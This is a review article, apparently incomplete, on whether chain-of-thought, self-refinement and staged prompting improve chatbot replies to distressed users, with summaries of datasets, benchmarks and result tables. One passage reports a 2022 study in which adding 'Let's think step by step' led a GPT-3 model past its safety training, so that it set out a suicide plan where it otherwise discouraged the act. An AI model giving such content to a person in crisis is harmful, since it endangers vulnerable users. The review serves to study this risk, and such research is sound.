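# Do chain-of-thought, self-refinement and staged prompting improve AI replies in emotionally sensitive conversations?

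## Sensitive conversations and the prompting scaffolds tried on them

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next words. Some people write to chatbots about a death, a divorce or a wish to die. A sensitive conversation is one in which the user discloses distress, loss, conflict, risk of self-harm or another matter where a poor reply can hurt.

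Developers can try to improve a model's replies by training it further or by changing only its instructions. A prompting scaffold is a set of instructions that makes the model do intermediate work before its final reply. The model may reason in writing first, criticise and rewrite its own draft, or work through stages such as assessing, planning and replying.

Most research on prompting in mental health has aimed to detect problems rather than improve replies. *Prompt engineering for digital mental health* (Priyadarshana, Senanayake and colleagues, 2024) tabulates 17 studies, nearly all of which used prompts to detect depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts in people's writing or speech. A benchmark can check detection against a right answer, but there are usually several good ways to reply to a person and many bad ones.

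### Everyday distress, emotional support and crisis

Suppose a user writes: "My mum died three weeks ago. My brother wants to clear out her flat this weekend and I can't even open the door. Everyone keeps telling me I should be coping by now." Studies often mix three tasks that could start from this message.

Replying empathically to everyday distress is the least demanding task. The model has to notice what the writer feels and acknowledge it, and one good reply can be enough. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) describes noticing and acknowledging feelings as a key communicative skill.

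Emotional support takes longer. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defines a conversation as successful if the person's bad feeling, rated for intensity on a scale of, say, 1 to 5, is less intense at the end. The supporter explores the problem, comforts the person and helps them act, so empathy is only one component. With the bereaved user, the supporter might ask what makes the door so hard to open and, some turns later, talk about what to tell the brother.

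Crisis handling is needed when someone may be in danger. If the user added "I just want to be with her", the reply would have to treat that as a possible reference to suicide and point towards human help. Even a warm reply about grief would be bad if it missed the hint. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

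A change that helps in a crisis may do nothing for ordinary sadness. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", a feature for cases of self-harm and harm to others, and reported that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies with and without it. A reply can also score well for warmth and still let the user down. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested mainstream chatbots with simulated users whose emotions escalated, and found cases where empathy crowded out responsibility.

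### The two datasets

Most studies of scaffolds draw their test conversations from two public collections, ESConv and EmpatheticDialogues.

Liu and colleagues built ESConv, a set of multi-turn emotional support conversations between crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online. Applicants for the supporter role took a tutorial with an exam, which 425 of 5,449 passed. Each help-seeker filled in a survey about their problem and feelings, then chatted with a supporter. Before writing each message, the supporter had to choose a support strategy, the kind of move the reply would make. ESConv has eight strategy labels: question, restatement or paraphrasing, reflection of feelings, self-disclosure, affirmation and reassurance, providing suggestions, information, and "others".

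The original paper describes 1,053 conversations with an average of 29.8 messages. Later studies use a larger version, which *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) describes as 1,300 conversations of 16 to 120 turns. Help-seekers' average rating of their emotional intensity fell from 4.04 before the chat to 2.14 after it. The team selected conversations partly by this fall, so the dataset has few examples of failed support. The original problem categories are ongoing depression, job crisis, breakup, trouble with friends and academic pressure. They don't include bereavement, so results may not carry over to the message above. Despite these limits, the dataset had 330 citations by June 2025, according to *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of the field.

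EmpatheticDialogues is bigger but much shallower, with 24,850 chats averaging 4.31 messages. 810 US crowdworkers wrote both sides. One worker took an emotion word, described in writing a time they had felt that way, and then told a second worker about it in the chat. The second worker saw neither the word nor the description and responded only to the chat messages. Rashkin and colleagues did not train the listeners in emotional support, and the data have no strategy labels. The 32 emotion labels include "proud" and "excited" as well as "devastated" and "ashamed", so many of the chats involve no distress.

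Neither team set out to cover crises. Liu and colleagues intended to cover the help that friends or family give, and left out techniques that require professional experience.

### Why the plain reply is already supportive

After its first training, a language model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer a message. Given the bereaved user's message, it might write more of the forum post instead of a reply. Developers address this with instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on requests paired with good responses. They usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and developers train the model towards the kind they prefer. Deng and colleagues call the two methods the de facto standard, and the chatbots they tested generally kept a safe and polite tone.

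Some developers take extra steps for sensitive topics. OpenAI had clinicians write ideal replies to mental-health prompts and rate different models' replies, and it trained ChatGPT towards the behaviour it wanted. A current chatbot will therefore offer condolences and reassurance without a prompting scaffold.

Plain replies from a strong model are already a strong baseline. In *Chain-of-Conceptual-Thought Elicits Daily Conversation in Large Language Models*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had four interns score replies for satisfaction on a five-point scale. Plain replies from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, averaged 3.50, the human replies in the datasets 3.30, and replies from the much smaller Llama 3 8B 2.60. There were only four raters, and the gap between GPT-4o and the human replies is small, but a scaffold has less room to improve a strong model's replies than a weak model's.

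### One message, four ways of answering

In direct prompting, the baseline, the model replies without intermediate steps. The bereaved user might get a sentence of sympathy, a sentence saying that grief has no timetable, and three suggestions they didn't ask for, such as asking the brother to wait, taking a friend along and looking for a counsellor.

Chain-of-thought (CoT) is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The developer instructs the model to think first about what the person feels and needs. The model then writes something like "the loss is recent, the brother has set a deadline, the user hasn't asked for advice", followed by the reply, which is all the user sees. Structured emotional reasoning fixes the steps in advance: the model identifies the emotion (grief, perhaps shame at not coping), then the cause (the flat, the deadline), then a support strategy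 (reflect the feeling, ask one question). In thinking mode, a setting of models trained to reason, the model writes hidden or separate reasoning before its reply without being told to.

In self-refinement, one model drafts a reply, criticises it and rewrites it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method. The criticism should be specific, pointing to particular phrases, and actionable, proposing a change. For the draft above, it might read: "The reply mentions the counsellor before the flat. Cut the list and respond to the door she can't open." The model then writes a new version from the draft and the criticism, and the loop repeats until a stopping rule applies or four rounds have passed. Gu and colleagues also tested a variant that uses less computation, in which the model revises within a single response.

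Staged prompting splits the writing of a reply into separate model calls or phases. The first call might assess the message, noting a recent bereavement, family conflict and no sign of suicidal thoughts. The second uses that assessment to choose a strategy, such as reflecting the user's feelings and holding back advice. The third writes a reply that follows the strategy. The content can look much like structured emotional reasoning, but each stage has its own prompt, and a developer can inspect the assessment or switch the user to a crisis procedure before the model writes a reply.

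| Method | Model calls for one reply | What the user waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 1 | The reply |
| Chain-of-thought | Usually 1 | The reasoning, then the reply |
| Self-refinement | 3 for one full round, up to 9 for four | Every draft and every criticism |
| Staged prompting (assess, plan, reply) | 3 | Each stage in turn |

Figures for the extra tokens, time and money have to come from neighbouring tasks. On a test of privacy judgements, *1-2-3 Check* (2025) reports an average of 166 tokens (word pieces) for a single call, 641 with chain-of-thought and 896 with three agents in sequence. With GPT-4.1, the three agents took 38 seconds, compared with 4 for a single agent. Running calls in parallel reduces the delay. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), the staged system made 1.7 times as many calls and cost twice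 as much, but took only 1.31 times as long. The stages of an assess-plan-reply chain can't run in parallel, because each needs the output of the one before. Money is perhaps a smaller concern than delay. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), a structured psychiatric interviewer used 13.1 times as many tokens as a plain one but still cost about 11 US cents per interview, because most of its input was repeated text that the provider bills at a discount.

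Delay matters more when the person waiting is upset, and OpenAI has changed its policy on which model should reply. In September 2025, it planned to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, expecting more helpful replies (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). By October, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), it was sending many of them to the faster GPT-5 Instant so that help would arrive sooner.

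### Why anyone expected the scaffolds to help

Much of the optimism about chain-of-thought prompting came from results on arithmetic. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed large models a few worked examples and saw clear gains on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic tasks. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples with only the words "Let's think step by step". An instruction-tuned model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems, but they found no gain on commonsense questions.

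That exception turned out to be the more general pattern. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) pooled 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic reasoning, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without. In their closest test to a conversation, models planned a free-form answer before writing it, and the improvement was only mild. One reason, according to Gu and colleagues, is that conversation has no clearly defined reasoning steps and no standard answer to check each step against.

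In tests by Madaan and colleagues, self-refinement barely improved GPT-4's mathematics (from 92.9% to 93.1%), but refined replies in ordinary dialogue beat first drafts by 74.6% to 25.4% in preference comparisons. Arithmetic results, good or bad, are therefore a poor guide to how well self-refinement works in conversation.

The other reason to hope that scaffolds help comes from how people learn to support each other. Liu and colleagues adapted their framework from the psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills, whose stages are exploration, insight and action. They replaced insight with comforting because reinterpreting someone's feelings is risky for an inexperienced supporter. Exploration comes first because a supporter who doesn't yet understand the problem may give irrelevant advice, such as telling the person to go for a walk, which can offend or even harm them. This risk explains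 the interest in advice restraint, which means not offering solutions when the user wants to be heard. A scaffold that makes the model assess before it advises follows the same order. Supporters learn to treat that order as a default and adapt it. They also learn that comfort alone may leave someone stuck, as it might the bereaved user, who has a deadline on Saturday.

There is some evidence that it matters when a model uses each strategy. Liu and colleagues trained a small dialogue model to pick a strategy before each message and compared it with a version that picked strategies at random in the same overall proportions. People who chatted with both preferred the trained choices in 56 of 100 conversations and the random ones in 36. However, this model learned to choose strategies through training, while a scaffold has to get the same effect from instructions alone.

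### The comparison and its scores

Testing a scaffold requires comparing it with direct prompting on the same model, because if a scaffolded GPT-4o beats a plain Llama 3 8B, the difference may come entirely from the model.

Even in a study of one model, the baseline has to be checked, because models often reason without being asked to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons nothing prevented the "direct" answer from containing written reasoning. They got a true direct answer by writing its opening words for the model and cutting it off a few words later. On mathematics problems, chain-of-thought improved one commercial model's score by 16.0 points over this baseline, but by only 2.7 over the usual one. The method works when the answer is a number or a short phrase, but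 a condolence can't be cut off after 16 tokens. Researchers studying sensitive conversations therefore have to switch reasoning off or check the output for it, and the flagship models of three leading developers no longer allow reasoning to be switched off.

Studies compare replies using three kinds of score. An overlap metric, such as BLEU or ROUGE, scores a reply by the words it shares with a reference reply, usually written by a crowdworker. An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares replies in place of a person. Human ratings come from lay people or clinicians.

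Which model looks better can depend on the measure used. Liu and colleagues also compared their strategy-picking model with one trained on the same conversations without strategies. The strategy-picking model had a slightly lower BLEU-2 score, which counts shared words and word pairs (5.35 against 5.45). But people who chatted with both models preferred it by 51 conversations to 34, a difference that was significant at a lenient level (p < 0.1).

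## Asking the model to think step by step before it replies

The simplest prompting scaffold is one sentence added to the prompt, usually "Let's think step by step". Researchers call this zero-shot chain-of-thought because the prompt contains no worked examples. The reasoning is free-form because the prompt doesn't specify which steps to take.

### How the reasoning changes the reply

A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each one from everything before it. In direct prompting, it draws the reply y from the probabilities p(y | x), where x is the user's message. With chain-of-thought, it first draws some reasoning r from p(r | x), then the reply from p(y | x, r), so the reply depends partly on what the model has just written about the user.

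When reasoning about the bereaved user who can't open the door of their mother's flat, the model might write, "Everyone expects them to be coping. They may feel judged as well as sad." Its reply will then probably acknowledge the feeling of being judged, which a reply written without this reasoning could easily miss. But the model might instead write, "Problem: the brother's deadline. Options: postpone, delegate, hire a clearance firm," or treat the closed door as a symptom and list disorders. The reply would then most likely be a plan or an assessment, with a line of sympathy at the top.

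The wording of the prompt may encourage models to give advice too early. Kojima and colleagues found that "Let's think step by step" helped most on arithmetic, and much of the step-by-step text that models learn from is probably instructions and worked solutions. Models tend to advise too early anyway. *PEER* (2025), which proposes fixed reasoning steps for emotional support, reports that even strong models often fall back on generic empathy or premature advice.

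On tasks with a right answer, reasoning clearly helps on average. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two small models on 25 tasks. Chain-of-thought raised average accuracy from 46% to 69% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 77% on Qwen 2.5 7B, although it did worse than a direct answer on some tasks.

They also studied how the reasoning helps by copying the model's internal state at different points in its reasoning into the direct prompt and checking whether the model then answered correctly. They used the states that worked and those that didn't to build a direction for each question, then shifted the direct prompt's state in that direction once, before the model wrote anything. Accuracy rose to 85% and 86%, with a tenth of the tokens. The reasoning text therefore seems to help by putting the model into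 a useful state, though not always. Building the direction requires knowing the right answer, so nobody could use this method for a condolence.

### "Step by step" against "in their shoes"

In *Investigating the Effects of Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought on Empathetic Dialogue Generation*, a paper for a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Lee, Lee and colleagues tested whether the phrase "Let's think step by step" improved empathic replies from InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI. The baseline was zero-shot in-context learning, in which the prompt sets out the task without examples or a request to reason. On a range of metrics, the phrase did not sufficiently improve the model's empathic reasoning over this baseline.

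Another one-line instruction told the model to imagine one of the two people in the conversation in the other's position. This perspective-taking prompt improved emotion accuracy by 21% and intent accuracy by 7% compared with chain-of-thought. Intent is what a reply is meant to do, such as console or ask a question.

These figures compare the two instructions, so they don't show how much perspective-taking improves on direct prompting. Accuracy measures agreement with a label, and a reply can have the right emotion and intent but still be clumsy. The labels also can't show whether a grieving person would feel understood.

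A plausible explanation for the difference is that "step by step" tells the model to work in order but not what to think about, while the perspective-taking prompt directs it to the user's experience. For the bereaved user, that means what it's like to stand at that door, rather than the logistics of clearing a flat.

Research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes, supports the same conclusion. *Think Twice* (2023) reports that perspective-taking prompts improve models' answers to questions about characters in short stories, compared with baselines that include zero-shot chain-of-thought. However, whether the instruction works depends on the model's training. Versions of Llama 2 without instruction tuning responded to it by continuing the question. Story questions also have correct answers, so better scores on them don't guarantee kinder replies.

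### Five prompts in a spoken-dialogue system

*Leveraging Chain of Thought towards Empathetic Spoken Dialogue without Corresponding Question-Answering Data* (Xie, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain from chain-of-thought, in a model that listens to speech and answers in text. The researchers left the chat model, Llama 2 7B, unchanged and trained small adapters that convert sound into input it can use. They trained the adapters on only two tasks, transcribing speech and naming the speaker's emotion, with no examples of answering a spoken question.

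They then compared five prompts. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 for content (staying on topic and answering appropriately) and for empathy (responding to the speaker's emotional state).

| Prompt | Content | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| No chain-of-thought | 2.14 | 1.35 |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 3.37 | 3.14 |
| Chain-of-thought with predefined steps | 3.99 | 3.72 |
| Predefined steps plus reasoning about each | 2.81 | 2.97 |
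| Few-shot chain-of-thought (one worked example) | 1.79 | 3.43 |

The predefined steps were to transcribe the speech, identify the emotion and then respond. This prompt scored 2.37 points higher for empathy than the one without chain-of-thought, but probably mostly because the system often output a transcript or an emotion label instead of a reply when it had no chain-of-thought. A version without the emotion stage of training also tended to output transcripts, and it got the same empathy score, 1.35. The comparison therefore shows how to make a system that tends to transcribe speech reply to it instead, which a normal chatbot can already do.

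A more informative test would take a model that can already answer and prompt it with and without reasoning. Xie and colleagues connected a Llama 2 text model to separate speech-recognition software, but they ran it only with the chain-of-thought prompt, so the effect of the reasoning remains unknown. Adding a label for the speaker's emotion clearly raised the model's empathy score, from 2.87 with the transcript alone to 3.64.

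Among the four chain-of-thought prompts, predefined steps did better than free-form reasoning, which sometimes left out a necessary step. Adding reasons to the steps made the prompt longer, and longer prompts led to more repeated or meaningless words. With the worked example, the model focused too much on the text and too little on what the speaker had said. Its replies had the lowest content score of all but the second-highest empathy score, 3.43. GPT-4o apparently gave high empathy scores to replies with a caring tone even when they had little to do with the speaker.

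Even these differences call for caution. No people rated the replies. The team refined its prompts by trying them on samples from the test set, which may have inflated the top score. Part of that set consisted of factual questions and writing requests read by a synthetic voice in various emotional tones, which is very unlike a person disclosing a loss. And a 7B model from 2023 may fail to follow a long prompt that a current model would follow easily.

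### Recognising and reframing unhelpful thoughts

Cognitive reframing is a core technique of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which a person learns to see a negative experience in a more helpful way. In *Does “Reasoning” with Large Language Models Improve Recognizing, Generating and Reframing Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Qi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning methods help models with reframing.

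The study used 1,000 examples from PatternReframe, a dataset of invented people and their unhelpful thoughts. In one example, a parent whose only child wants a sibling assumes the child thinks they are a horrible parent. This thought is labelled "mind reading", a form of jumping to conclusions. In the reference reframe, the parent is grateful that they can give one child all their attention.

The models had four tasks: name the unhelpful pattern, write an unhelpful thought that fits a given pattern, reframe a thought, and reframe it with a specified strategy such as optimism. All the reasoning prompts ran on GPT-3.5, because newer models might have been trained on the dataset. Besides plain chain-of-thought, the team tried three more elaborate methods. Self-consistency samples several lines of reasoning and keeps the most consistent answer. Tree-of-thought explores branching lines of reasoning.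 Diagnosis-of-Thought makes the model separate facts from interpretations, consider the evidence for and against the thought, and summarise the beliefs behind it.

| GPT-3.5 with | Naming the pattern (accuracy) | Writing an unhelpful thought (ROUGE) | Reframing (ROUGE) | Reframing with a set strategy (ROUGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning prompt | 0.425 | 0.150 | 0.287 | 0.272 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.395 | 0.147 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
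| Self-consistency | 0.419 | 0.147 | 0.307 | 0.275 |
| Tree-of-thought | 0.434 | 0.146 | 0.160 | 0.166 |
| Diagnosis-of-Thought | 0.956 | 0.271 | 0.267 | 0.239 |

Plain chain-of-thought scored lower than no reasoning prompt on all four tasks. The drop in naming patterns is within the reported spread, and F1, another measure of the same task, rose slightly from 0.346 to 0.358, so the prompt probably made no difference there. It also made no real difference to writing unhelpful thoughts.

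The drop in reframing is larger. Scores fell on ROUGE, which can mark down a good reframe for being longer than the single reference or worded differently, and also on two measures that compare meaning, from 0.904 to 0.885 and from 0.902 to 0.872. Across all the models and methods, longer outputs were associated with better recognition of patterns and worse reframing scores. The model may analyse the thought well and then write something too long or too analytical, or the metric may penalise length. Human ratings could distinguish between these explanations, but Qi and colleagues collected none and had no feedback from mental health professionals.

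According to the paper's summary, reasoning prompts on GPT-3.5 consistently beat models trained to reason, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. But GPT-3.5 with plain chain-of-thought named patterns less accurately than either model. The comparisons are also between different models, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning the way switching thinking on and off in one model can.

Diagnosis-of-Thought raised GPT-3.5's accuracy in naming thinking patterns by 53 points, to 95.6%. It was designed for this task, which could explain a good part of the gain. Still, no other reasoning prompt moved accuracy by more than three points, so the result needs replication. The method did not help with reframing, where it scored slightly below the plain model. Self-consistency came out ahead there, but only by 0.02 against a spread of about 0.13. Even on these metrics, recognising what is wrong with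 someone's thinking and writing something helpful about it seem to be separate skills.

### An early warning about safety

The best-known warning against chain-of-thought in sensitive settings is *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* (Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The study tested whether the phrase "Let's think step by step" made three versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's main model before ChatGPT, more likely to rely on stereotypes or encourage harmful behaviour.

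To test for stereotypes, the researchers gave the models ambiguous questions whose right answer was some form of "unknown". To test for harmful behaviour, they had a model write 200 plainly harmful questions, then read each answer and labelled it as encouraging or discouraging the behaviour. When asked how to die by suicide, the model discouraged it and gave a crisis line if it answered directly, but set out a plan if it answered step by step.

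On the stereotype questions, chain-of-thought lowered the share of unbiased answers by an average of 17.5 points for text-davinci-002. For text-davinci-003, which had better training on human preferences, it raised the share by about 2 points on average but still lowered it in a third of the settings. When the researchers added an instruction to treat people equally and to choose "unknown" when information was missing, chain-of-thought still lowered the share by 11.8 points for text-davinci-002, but by only about one point for text-davinci-003.

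The harmful questions showed the opposite pattern. The newest model, text-davinci-003, discouraged the harmful behaviour in 78% of its answers without chain-of-thought, but in only 25% with it. The older models barely changed, because they discouraged the behaviour in only 19% of their answers even without chain-of-thought. The paper's headline figure, an average fall of 19.4 points, therefore comes almost entirely from text-davinci-003.

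Shaikh and colleagues suggest that a prompt to "think" lets the model get around its safety training. The prompt's layout may have contributed, because "Let's think step by step" stood at the start of the model's answer, where a refusal would normally begin, and so already committed the model to listing steps. In a sample of 50 answers that turned harmful, the reasoning always set out the harmful steps openly. In 13% of them, the reasoning first expressed some hesitation, but the model usually went on to give the harmful content.

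The fall from 78% to 25% can't be used to predict how a 2026 model would respond to someone in crisis. The tests ended on December 14, 2022, two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Developers now train models to reason before answering, and they do safety training on models that reason by default. Also, a user who types "think step by step" into a current chatbot is adding the phrase to their own message, not to the start of the reply.

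The paper's practical advice is less dated. The paper warns developers in mental health and therapy not to assume that adding chain-of-thought will improve replies. A prompt that improves ordinary replies can remove safe behaviour that the model showed without it, and a test that covers only everyday distress would not reveal this.

### Whether reasoning amplifies emotional framing

Reasoning step by step about an emotional message might help the model keep the emotion in proportion, or it might increase the emotion's influence with each sentence. Two studies from 2026 reach different conclusions, though neither tested replies to distressed people.

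In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) had 23 small models play decision games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses whether to cooperate. They used a technique called activation steering rather than describing emotions to the models. They recorded how a model's internal activity differed when it read about events that had made people angry, sad or happy, then added that difference to its activity while it made its choice.

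The size of the effect is the average of |y_e − y_0| / R, where y_0 is the model's neutral decision, y_e is its decision under the emotion, and R is the range of possible answers. With chain-of-thought, the shift was larger in 18 of the 23 models. For Qwen3-4B, it grew from 15.8% of the range to 23.9%. Qwen3's built-in thinking mode also increased sensitivity to emotion, and longer thinking was associated with more emotional words and larger shifts. The researchers think that an early bias can build up as the reasoning continues.

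The researchers' control makes it doubtful that the effect is specific to emotion. They also steered each model in a random direction, and with chain-of-thought this shifted decisions slightly more than emotional steering did in all 23 models. Chain-of-thought increased the random shifts in much the same way as the emotional ones. In most models, though, the emotional shifts leaned slightly more towards what psychologists would expect from people. The safer conclusion is that reasoning makes small models more sensitive to internal disturbances in general, including emotional ones.

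In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) put the emotion in the text, as a real user would. The models they tested had to apply fixed rules to loans, grade appeals and emergency triage. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rules require 680. The applicant may add a vivid story of hardship and danger, or a passage of similar length about a botanical garden. Either way, the model should refuse the loan.

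When the story was emotional, the decisions of two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, shifted by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.3 to +6.5). The researchers had set 3 points as the limit for a negligible effect, and this interval, based on only 581 valid answers, extends well past it in both directions. They found no shift, but a moderate one is still possible. Their main test, on eight other models with far more answers, gave −0.1 points (−1.7 to +1.4). This is much stronger evidence of a negligible effect, but it wasn't a test of added reasoning.

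In its written reasoning, R1 mentioned the story in every emotional case and explicitly rejected it as irrelevant before applying the rules. That is the right way to apply a credit threshold, but it would be a bad way to treat the bereaved user, whose feelings are the reason for the message. Chun and Elkins limit their finding to rule-bound decisions and leave open how models should respond where empathy is appropriate.

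The two results can both be true, because they come from different conditions. The first concerns small models that were disturbed internally and had no clear right answer to find. The second concerns more capable models that could identify the story and had a rule to check. A conversation about grief also contains a story, but it gives the model no rule to check. Chun and Elkins gave models three cases that needed judgement, and one of these, about whether a student had made "substantial progress", produced a shift of 8.2 points. The interval included zero, so this is only a hint that emotion matters more when the rules are vague.

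### Health questions with an official answer

Chain-of-thought does much better when a sensitive subject comes with an official recommendation. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) tested models with questions about cancer screening, preventive medication and other preventive care, covering all 142 official recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force.

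For each of the ten models in the 2026 round, chain-of-thought gave the best agreement with the guidance of any prompting method tested. GPT-5.5 rose from 81.29% with the basic prompt to 95.96%, and the weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, rose from 50.36% to 64.25%. The questions came from simulated users, and a language model judged the agreement. Other models wrote the chain-of-thought prompts, so these may have differed from the basic prompt in more than the request to think step by step. Even so, the improvement is hard to dismiss because it appeared in all ten models.

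Much of the disagreement with the guidance came from answers that hedged, either by giving no definite recommendation or by telling the user to look for more information. Chain-of-thought reduced the share of such answers from 84.71% to 72.27%. Someone deciding whether to have a screening test may want a firm recommendation, but the bereaved user hasn't asked for one. Firmer advice about the flat could be the kind of premature advice that a good supporter holds back.

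## Reasoning models with thinking switched on and off

Developers trained reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 to think step by step before answering, whereas a prompt to think step by step leaves the model unchanged. Many newer models let the user switch thinking mode on or off.

### How trained reasoning differs from a prompt

Developers train this kind of reasoning mainly through reinforcement learning. The model writes some reasoning r and then an answer y to a problem x. A program or another model scores the answer, and training makes reasoning that led to a high score more likely. Over many rounds, this changes p(r | x), and the model tends to write longer reasoning, check its steps and try another approach when one fails. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt changes only x, so the model writes the kinds of step-by-step text it had already learned to produce.

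Mathematics and programming suit this training because a program can check the answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLVER* that the method has advanced in such domains, but that few researchers have tried it on dialogue. A model that learned to reason on equations might also treat a message about grief as a problem to solve.

The obvious way to find out is to compare a reasoning model, A, with an ordinary chat model, B. But if S is the average score of a model's replies, the gap between the two has two parts:

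S(A, thinking on) − S(B) = [S(A, thinking on) − S(A, thinking off)] + [S(A, thinking off) − S(B)]

Comparing a reasoning model with a different model that doesn't reason mixes the effect of thinking with every other difference between them, including their size, their training data and how their developers taught them to talk to people. Only a test of one model with thinking on and off isolates the effect of thinking.

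A developer can use that comparison to decide whether to switch thinking on. It doesn't show whether training a model to reason has changed how it talks, because such a change could also appear with thinking off.

### Simulated conversations and the advice-restraint scale

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes both comparisons in conversations about emotional support. It covers 49 models from eight families, released over 24 months, and about 17,800 scored conversations.

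Language models wrote 30 scenarios for each of seven topics, including loneliness, grief and trauma. Each scenario has an opening message and a short description of the person sending it. GPT-5.5 played that person for three turns, without seeing the scoring criteria, and the model under test replied each time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read the whole conversation and scored it on nine dimensions, doing so twice for the main results. Four judges from four other model families also scored a sample of 297 conversations.

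One dimension was advice restraint, scored from 1 to 10. A model gets the lowest score if it offers solutions in any turn to someone who is clearly venting. It gets a middling score if it acknowledges the person's feelings but gives advice straight away. It gets a high score if it holds back advice nobody asked for, or offers it gently after responding properly to what the person said. The reply that gave the bereaved user a sentence of sympathy and three suggestions would score in the middle.

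The leading models averaged 8.28 for advice restraint and 9.60 for safety calibration, which covers how they handle signs of acute risk. Advice restraint was the weakest dimension in 18 of 36 combinations of model and test set, although Huang and colleagues call it the weakest across the board. Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-5, for example, scored lower for matching the user's emotional tone than for advice restraint.

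Models wrote the scenarios, played the users and produced all these scores. Huang and colleagues had no people score replies on the same scale, and their judges' scores correlated only moderately, at about 0.40, with the ratings ESConv participants gave their own conversations. The main results also depend on a single judge, whose developer made some of the models tested. The improvement in advice restraint from Sonnet 4.6's predecessor to Sonnet 4.6 was 1.42 points when Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, 1.00 when GPT-5.4 was, and 0.38 when GLM-5 was.

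### The claim that reasoning hurts, and its retraction

Huang and colleagues first compared three reasoning models with different chat models. On advice restraint, o3 scored 2.21 points below GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.92 below DeepSeek-V3.2, and GLM-Z1-9B scored 2.74 below GLM-4-9B. None of the 95% intervals came near zero. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that reasoning makes models worse at holding back advice, and suggested that this happens because the models reason their way into offering more solutions.

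OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo, a chat model of its time, on all nine dimensions, by an average of 0.85. The later reasoning models looked worse partly because the researchers compared them with much better chat models.

The researchers then ran each of 11 models with thinking on and off, using up to 27 of the same scenarios and three scoring runs. Sonnet 4.6 made all 1,973 judgements.

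| Model | Change in advice restraint with thinking on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.51 | +0.77 to +2.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.15 | +0.67 to +1.65 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.39 | −0.47 to +1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.33 | +0.08 to +0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.21 | −0.19 to +0.62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.13 | −0.56 to +0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.19 | −0.58 to +0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.24 | −0.54 to +0.03 |
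| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.25 | −0.56 to +0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.38 | −0.82 to +0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.55 | −1.41 to +0.33 |

With thinking switched on, three models got significantly better and none got significantly worse. The average change, weighting each model equally, was +0.17 (interval −0.17 to +0.57). Huang and colleagues retracted their earlier claim. Reasoning models scored about two points lower than the chat models they were compared with, but switching thinking on doesn't produce such a gap.

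The result is strong evidence that thinking does no large, general harm, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference to a particular model. For Qwen3-32B, which had only 17 usable scenarios, the interval includes a fall of more than a point.

The three gains should also be interpreted cautiously. The gain for Opus 4.5 is small, and its interval only just excludes zero, which can easily happen by chance when researchers test 11 models. Without the two largest gains, the average change is −0.09, with an interval from −0.28 to +0.12. The largest gain, for Qwen3.5-27B, may partly reflect a fault in the model. Elsewhere in the study, it leaked its reasoning into the visible reply 28% of the time. If it did this more often with thinking off, the judge would have marked down those replies for including a plan the user shouldn't have seen.

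The test used one judge and measured one dimension, so it would have missed a change in warmth that left the amount of advice the same. Researchers cannot repeat it on flagship models that always reason.

### GPT-5's advice and one instruction to listen

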